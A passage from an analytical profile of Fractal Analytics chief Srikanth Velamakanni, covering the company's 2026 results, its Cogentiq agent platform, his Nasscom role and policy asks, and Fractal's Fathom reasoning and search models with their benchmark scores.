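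Healthcare and life sciences accounted for most of the growth in the September quarter, with revenue up 79% from a year earlier. If the industry made up about 17% of revenue in the year-earlier quarter, as it did over that half-year, it contributed about 13 of the 20 percentage points of growth. Revenue grew by 30% in financial services and by 11% in consumer goods and retail. Velamakanni had predicted in July that technology, media and telecoms would recover, and revenue there rose by 6% from the previous quarter.

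Fractal has also become slightly less dependent on its ten largest clients, which provided 51.8% of revenue in the June quarter, down from 55.9% a year earlier.

Qure.ai reduced Fractal's profits throughout this period because Fractal has to include its share of Qure.ai's losses in its own results. That share was ₹23 crore in the June quarter. Bhat had told analysts in March that cuts at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had hurt Qure.ai. Qure.ai's revenue still grew 160% from a year earlier, to ₹24 crore in the June quarter.

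Fractal's cash flow was weaker than its profits in the first half of FY27. Its operations used ₹103 crore in the June quarter, when it paid annual bonuses, and brought in ₹79.3 crore in the September quarter, according to Makhana Mornings' *Fractal’s growth story looks different through currency and cash* (2026). Fractal still had ₹1,639 crore in cash and similar investments at the end of June. It had used part of the share sale proceeds to repay all its long-term debt.

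### Cogentiq

Cogentiq is Fractal's platform for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a business. It runs on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or on Fractal's own. Fractal adds a map of what the client's data mean, showing, for example, which records in different systems refer to the same customer. Specialised agents then use machine-learning tools that read data directly from the client's systems.

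One version of Cogentiq helps insurers decide which risks to cover and at what price. If a business applied to insure a warehouse, for example, one AI agent would read the application, another would look up past claims and a third would run a pricing model. An employee would then approve or change the quote. Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Launches Cogentiq E-Commerce* describes a version for online sellers that can be running two days after a client signs up. A healthcare provider used the platform to automate quality checks on its call-centre work, according to Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Launches Cogentiq, an Agentic AI Platform to drive Enterprise Performance*.

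Errors can build up when agents work in sequence. If five steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77% of the time. Velamakanni told analysts that Fractal deals with this by having people approve or correct the output. The system records whether each correction improves or worsens the result, so a client can reduce human checks as the agents become more reliable.

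Clients pay the model's supplier directly for usage and pay Fractal for a licence or finished work. This protects Fractal if a client's usage costs more than expected, but Fractal earns nothing extra from heavier usage unless its own contract allows for it.

On the November results call, Velamakanni said that in many competitive situations Cogentiq beats every alternative, including systems that clients build themselves. He also told Business Standard (*Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth*, 2026) that product revenue was starting to follow a "hockey stick" curve, which stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply. But Fractal's AI products, including Cogentiq, together made up only 4% of revenue. They were bringing in just over ₹150 crore a year, up 39%.

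Product revenue grew about twice as fast as the company as a whole, but from a small base. It accounted for only about one-fifteenth of Fractal's revenue growth over the year. If both growth rates continued, products would take about eleven years to reach a fifth of revenue.

Cogentiq's share of revenue is probably even smaller. Asper.ai's subscriptions were worth about US$9 million a year in June, or roughly ₹85 crore. If the product total includes them, Cogentiq and the other products together would account for less than 2% of revenue. Cogentiq had more than ten clients by July, and Velamakanni said that product deals are much smaller than service contracts. Cogentiq's sales do not yet support his claim that it beats everything else available, though they may well grow quickly.

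### Plans and share price in late 2026

Velamakanni also hopes that large contracts and acquisitions will speed up growth. Fractal counts deals worth more than US$10 million as large. In August, Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Wins US$17M+ Multi-Year AI Deal* (2026) announced one with an American healthcare organisation. This is probably the healthcare contract that he described in July as one of the largest in the company's history. Six clients each brought in more than US$20 million in the year to September, up from four a year earlier. Fractal Analytics' *Fractal establishes India Business Unit to meet increasing demand* (2026), also from August, announced a new unit to sell to large Indian companies, leading with its Cogentiq products.

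In early November Velamakanni told Business Standard that acquisitions had not yet contributed to growth. Less than two weeks later he told Reuters that Fractal was discussing possible deals with 20 to 25 start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fractal Weighs AI Startup Deals to Add Talent and Industry Expertise*. Fractal had recently completed a Swiss transaction involving employees, assets and liabilities.

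In August the shares were trading about 10% below their February offer price. The brokerage Kotak set a target of ₹1,000 that month, 24% above the previous day's close, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Fractal Analytics Share Price* (2026). That implies a close of about ₹806. Moneycontrol Hindi also reported that the shares rose by about 13% on 4 November, after the September results.

Velamakanni's goal is US$1 billion in annual revenue, and Fractal's revenue in the September quarter was equivalent to just over US$400 million a year. The company would reach the goal in early 2030 if it returned to growth of 30% a year, but not until 2036 at its recent constant-currency rate of 10%.

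## Nasscom, government advice and India's own AI models

Velamakanni became chair of Nasscom, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, on 23 April 2026, two months after Fractal's listing. Nasscom represents India's technology industry, which earns about US$300 billion a year. It publishes research, promotes voluntary standards and lobbies the government, but it cannot make policy or tell its members how to run their businesses.

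Nasscom's chair is an executive of a member company who keeps their regular job while serving. A full-time president, Rajesh Nambiar, runs the organisation. As chair, Velamakanni can speak for the industry and help choose what Nasscom asks for, but he does this with Nambiar and an executive council, so a Nasscom statement is not necessarily his own view.

He has held roles at Nasscom since 2014 and became vice-chair in September 2024. He had sat on the executive council for more than six years when he became chair, according to Fractal's *Srikanth Velamakanni Appointed Chairperson of Nasscom* (2026). He succeeded Sindhu Gangadharan as chair, who heads the Indian laboratories of the German software company SAP. Business Today reported that Kishor Patil, chief executive of the engineering software company KPIT, became vice-chair.

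### Priorities and the 2027-28 budget

Nasscom announced its priorities with the appointment, including AI agents for export, semiconductors, retraining and industry-led standards for responsible AI. In an interview that day, reported in Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026), Velamakanni said he wanted to restore the industry's revenue growth and expected companies to earn more per employee. He said Nasscom would also seek policy support for building AI capacity and teaching AI in the education system.

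He also said that Indian companies should spend more on technology. A year earlier, he had told Baruah (2025), in *We see Agentic AI as a Once-in-a-Lifetime Opportunity*, that they spent only 2% to 3% of revenue on it and should double that. Higher spending would help most of Nasscom's members, including Fractal with its new India unit.

Nasscom's largest request to the government since then came in November, as Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026) reported. It asked for a three-year scheme in the 2027-28 budget to support AI services and products that companies build and run from India. Nasscom argued that companies have to pay for development and retraining before the new work earns anything, and that small ones struggle to release staff from client projects. Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI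 Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth* reported that the scheme would tie training to supervised work on real projects and give smaller companies shared technical facilities.

Nasscom also asked for a cybersecurity programme for small businesses and a change to the tax on employee stock options in unlisted companies. If an employee pays ₹100 for a share worth ₹1,000, the tax department treats the ₹900 difference as salary. At a 30% rate, the employee owes ₹270, even if nobody will buy the share. Nasscom wants to delay the tax until the employee sells the share, the company lists or ten years pass, whichever comes first.

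Nasscom also wants to raise the salary ceiling on the tax deduction that companies receive for creating jobs from ₹25,000 to ₹100,000 a month, according to Prokerala's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). Fractal could gain from the AI scheme but not from the stock option change, since it is already listed. News reports of the requests quote Nasscom rather than Velamakanni, so they are weak evidence of his personal views.

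### Advice to the government

IIT Delhi's *Distinguished Alumni Awards* credits Velamakanni with advising the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology on open data and responsible AI, and contributing to the Defence AI Taskforce. It gives no dates and names no report or policy he helped write. The task force is probably the one the defence ministry set up in 2018 under Tata Sons chairman N. Chandrasekaran. The government created a Defence AI Council after that group reported, but how much Velamakanni contributed is unknown.

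### His case for Indian models

Nasscom calls Velamakanni an outspoken supporter of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself. The main question in India is whether the country should build its own foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

In 2024 he told Dataquest that India needed more shared computing power, so that people without access to AI chips could try out their ideas. He also wanted the government to pay small companies to solve public problems. He thought India's engineers gave it an advantage, because the country was producing talent for the world while net employment growth was negative in most large economies. He did not call for a national model in that interview.

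By March 2025 Velamakanni was proposing to build what Fractal called India's first large reasoning model, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Fractal asked the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that supports AI developers, for ₹76.6 crore of the ₹118.8 crore cost, according to StartupTalky's *Fractal Analytics Makes a Bid for the First Large Reasoning Model*. It planned three sizes, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Velamakanni said that India should put its effort into post-training, the later stage of development that teaches an existing model to reason.

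In September 2025 the government chose Fractal as one of eight new model builders, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. Velamakanni called the work "a national mission" in a LinkedIn post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* reports funding of ₹34.58 crore for Fractal, less than half of what it had asked for. If the plan still cost ₹118.8 crore, Fractal would have to find about ₹84 crore itself, twice what it had intended. The largest award, ₹988.6 crore, went to BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay.

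These statements are consistent, since a country can want both shared computing power and its own models. But from March 2025 Velamakanni was arguing for a policy that would pay his company, which was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What Fractal has built

Fractal's models include Kalaido, also spelt Kaleido, which Baruah calls India's first text-to-image diffusion model. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until an image matching a written description remains. Vaidya.ai, another Fractal product, helps people with medical diagnosis. Velamakanni told Baruah that such products should meet India's "unique needs".

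Fractal's reasoning models come from a research programme called Project Ramanujan, which began around 2024. The best documented is Fathom-R1-14B, which Fractal released in May 2025 for anyone to download and use. Velamakanni called it "just a tiny proof of what's possible" under the IndiaAI proposal (Chawla, 2025, *Fractal launches Fathom-R1-14B*).

Fractal built the 14-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, according to Fractal AI Research's *Fathom-R1-14B*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made that base model by training a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, on reasoning produced by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

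Fractal's researchers gathered about 100,000 mathematics problems from public collections and used them to train two versions of the base model. Both learned by imitating worked solutions. One trained on 5,000 problems of above-average difficulty that a model solved in 20% to 70% of attempts, moving from easier to harder ones over several rounds. The range excluded problems that a model always solved, because it would learn little from them.

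The researchers trained the other version on 9,500 problems with success rates of 40% or less, each paired with the shortest reasoning that solved it. The short examples were meant to keep the model from reasoning at unnecessary length. The researchers then merged the two versions by averaging their parameters. With equal weighting, for example, a parameter of 0.2 in one version and 0.4 in the other would become 0.3.

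The training took 176 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips and cost US$499, or about US$2.84 an hour. The US$499 excludes the researchers' pay and the far larger cost of making the base model.

Fractal tested the resulting model on the 2025 editions of two American contests for strong school students, AIME and HMMT. It attempted every problem 64 times. The table gives the average share of correct attempts and the share of problems for which the most common of the 64 answers was correct.

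| Model | AIME, average attempt | AIME, most common answer | HMMT, average attempt | HMMT, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.5% | 63.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Fathom-R1-14B | 52.7% | 76.7% | 35.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, low effort | 42.6% | 53.3% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, medium effort | 72.2% | 83.3% | 49.2% | 60.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini, low effort | 60.2% | 76.7% | 39.1% | 53.3% |
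| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3% | 83.3% | 42.2% | 56.7% |

Taking the most common answer raises the scores because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 25 of 64 attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears more than ten times, the right answer is the most common even though most attempts failed.

Fathom-R1-14B clearly improved on its base model for very little money. Fractal's claim that it performs at the level of o4-mini has weaker support. Fathom-R1-14B matched o4-mini on AIME only when each could make 64 attempts, and it averaged 7.5 percentage points lower per attempt. OpenAI's model was also running at its lowest effort setting. On HMMT, Fathom-R1-14B's lead of 3.3 points comes from one problem out of 30.

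Later models have scored much higher, and by the end of 2025 the strongest commercial ones could solve nearly every AIME problem. Among Indian models, Sarvam AI's largest has 106 billion parameters and scored 98.6% on Math500, an easier set of mathematics problems, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*. The scores given for the two Indian models come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. IMPRI's list of the first models from the IndiaAI Mission includes models from Sarvam, BharatGen and Gnani.ai, but none from Fractal.

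### Teaching a small model to search

In September 2025 Fractal's researchers published *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025), which describes a system that searches the web and writes reports. The system uses two models of 4 billion parameters each, one for searching and one for writing, both built from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

To train the search model, the researchers needed questions it could not answer from memory. They had two OpenAI models with web access write questions involving at least one fact from 2024 or later. Another model then made the clues vaguer, for instance by changing "University of Florida" to "a major southeastern university". The researchers kept a question only if both models with web access found the same correct answer and a model without web access failed. This left about 5,000 questions.

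The search model learned by trial and error. It made several attempts at each question, and the training method compared each attempt's reward with the average for that question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the correct attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

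To deal with this, the researchers dropped questions that the model solved at least 90% of the time, gave more weight to questions that still produced mixed results, and put an earlier success back in when every new attempt failed. They also needed to stop the model from repeating the same search, which happens when only the final answer earns a reward, so they had another AI model label each search as new or redundant and adjusted the reward accordingly.

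Singh and colleagues report the best results of any openly available system on several tests of web research. The work shows skill in post-training, the stage Velamakanni wanted India to concentrate on. It is much weaker evidence that Fractal could build a foundation model from scratch, because Chinese models supply most of the knowledge in both of its published Fathom systems.

### The argument against national models

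Many people in Indian technology think the country should not try to build its own foundation models. In The Federal's *Why India should stop worrying about building an AI foundational model*, Kumar Vembu, a co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, calls the wish for a ChatGPT rival a distraction and argues that India should work on education and on using AI. The argument is strong because capable models are already free to download, while a country that builds its own has to keep paying to replace them as foreign models improve.

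S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, told NDTV that using open models and focusing on applications had been "fairly sound advice". But after discussions with experts, the government decided that a country with a sixth of the world's people could not depend entirely on foreign models. An American restriction on access to advanced AI later strengthened that case, according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026).

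Velamakanni does not seem to have answered Vembu directly, but his preference for post-training is a partial reply. Post-training costs far less than building a model from scratch, and Indian developers can still shape the result. It addresses the worry about dependence less well. Nobody can withdraw a model that India has already downloaded, but if Chinese companies stopped releasing new ones, Fractal would have to keep building on old models or pay to train its own.

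### Jobs, risk and regulation

Velamakanni has said more about jobs than about any other effect of AI on society. In 2024 he told Dataquest that AI would help people in banking, law, advertising and insurance do their work with fewer hours "and, hence, fewer people". As Nasscom chair he has been more optimistic, saying in April 2026 that AI is "not going to be a threat" to India's technology industry and that companies will continue to hire, according to The Week's *AI to accelerate India's tech industry not a threat* (2026).

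He expects the new work to come from redesigning companies' processes around AI and replacing their old technology. In *100x Growth Possible Despite AI Deflationary Pressures* (2026), he called each a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity and said companies could raise their margins by charging for results.

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, for which the client pays US$30 an hour and staff cost US$20 an hour. The company earns US$30,000, of which US$10,000 is profit. If AI cuts the work to 100 hours, hourly billing brings in only US$3,000, with a profit of US$1,000. A fixed price of US$15,000 would halve the client's original bill and raise the profit to US$13,000, before the cost of the AI.

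The company would then need two projects to earn its old revenue but ten to keep the same staff busy, so Velamakanni could be right about revenue and margins but wrong about hiring.

The industry is still adding jobs, but its workforce is growing more slowly than its revenue. Nasscom's figures from early 2026, in a report carried by LexisNexis, show revenue growing by 6% and the workforce by about 2.2%, or 133,000 people. In June, Nasscom estimated that the industry earned US$10 billion to US$12 billion from AI services, according to Prokerala's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). That is only about 4% of total revenue, so AI services would have to grow a lot to replace much of the older business. In November, Nasscom acknowledged that AI could shrink the markets for software maintenance, infrastructure services and call centres, according to Times of Oman's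 *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

He has said little about other risks. When journalists asked about the climate impact of data centres in early 2026, he said that people had to weigh it against improvements in "the human condition". He told Baruah that clients were becoming more careful about how companies use their data and whether they can understand how a model works, and that earning their trust requires "a culture of responsibility". He expects machines to surpass human work, but he has not said much about whether such systems could become dangerous or what laws should govern them. Nasscom prefers industry-led standards, which suggests a light approach to regulation, but his own view may be stricter or looser.

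### Other posts and awards

Velamakanni is a co-founder and trustee of Plaksha University, a technology university in Punjab. He is also an independent director of the drone maker ideaForge, the training company NIIT and the drug maker Dr. Reddy's Laboratories. Nasscom has appointed him to the board of the Data Security Council of India, an industry body that works on cybersecurity and privacy.

His awards include IIT Delhi's Distinguished Alumni Award in 2025, IIM Ahmedabad's Young Alumni Achiever Award and an honorary doctorate from NIIT University. Dataquest named him its Path-breaker of the Year for 2024. He also won a 2023 Entrepreneur India award, which Fractal lists as Entrepreneur of the Year for large business and Nasscom lists as CEO of the Year.
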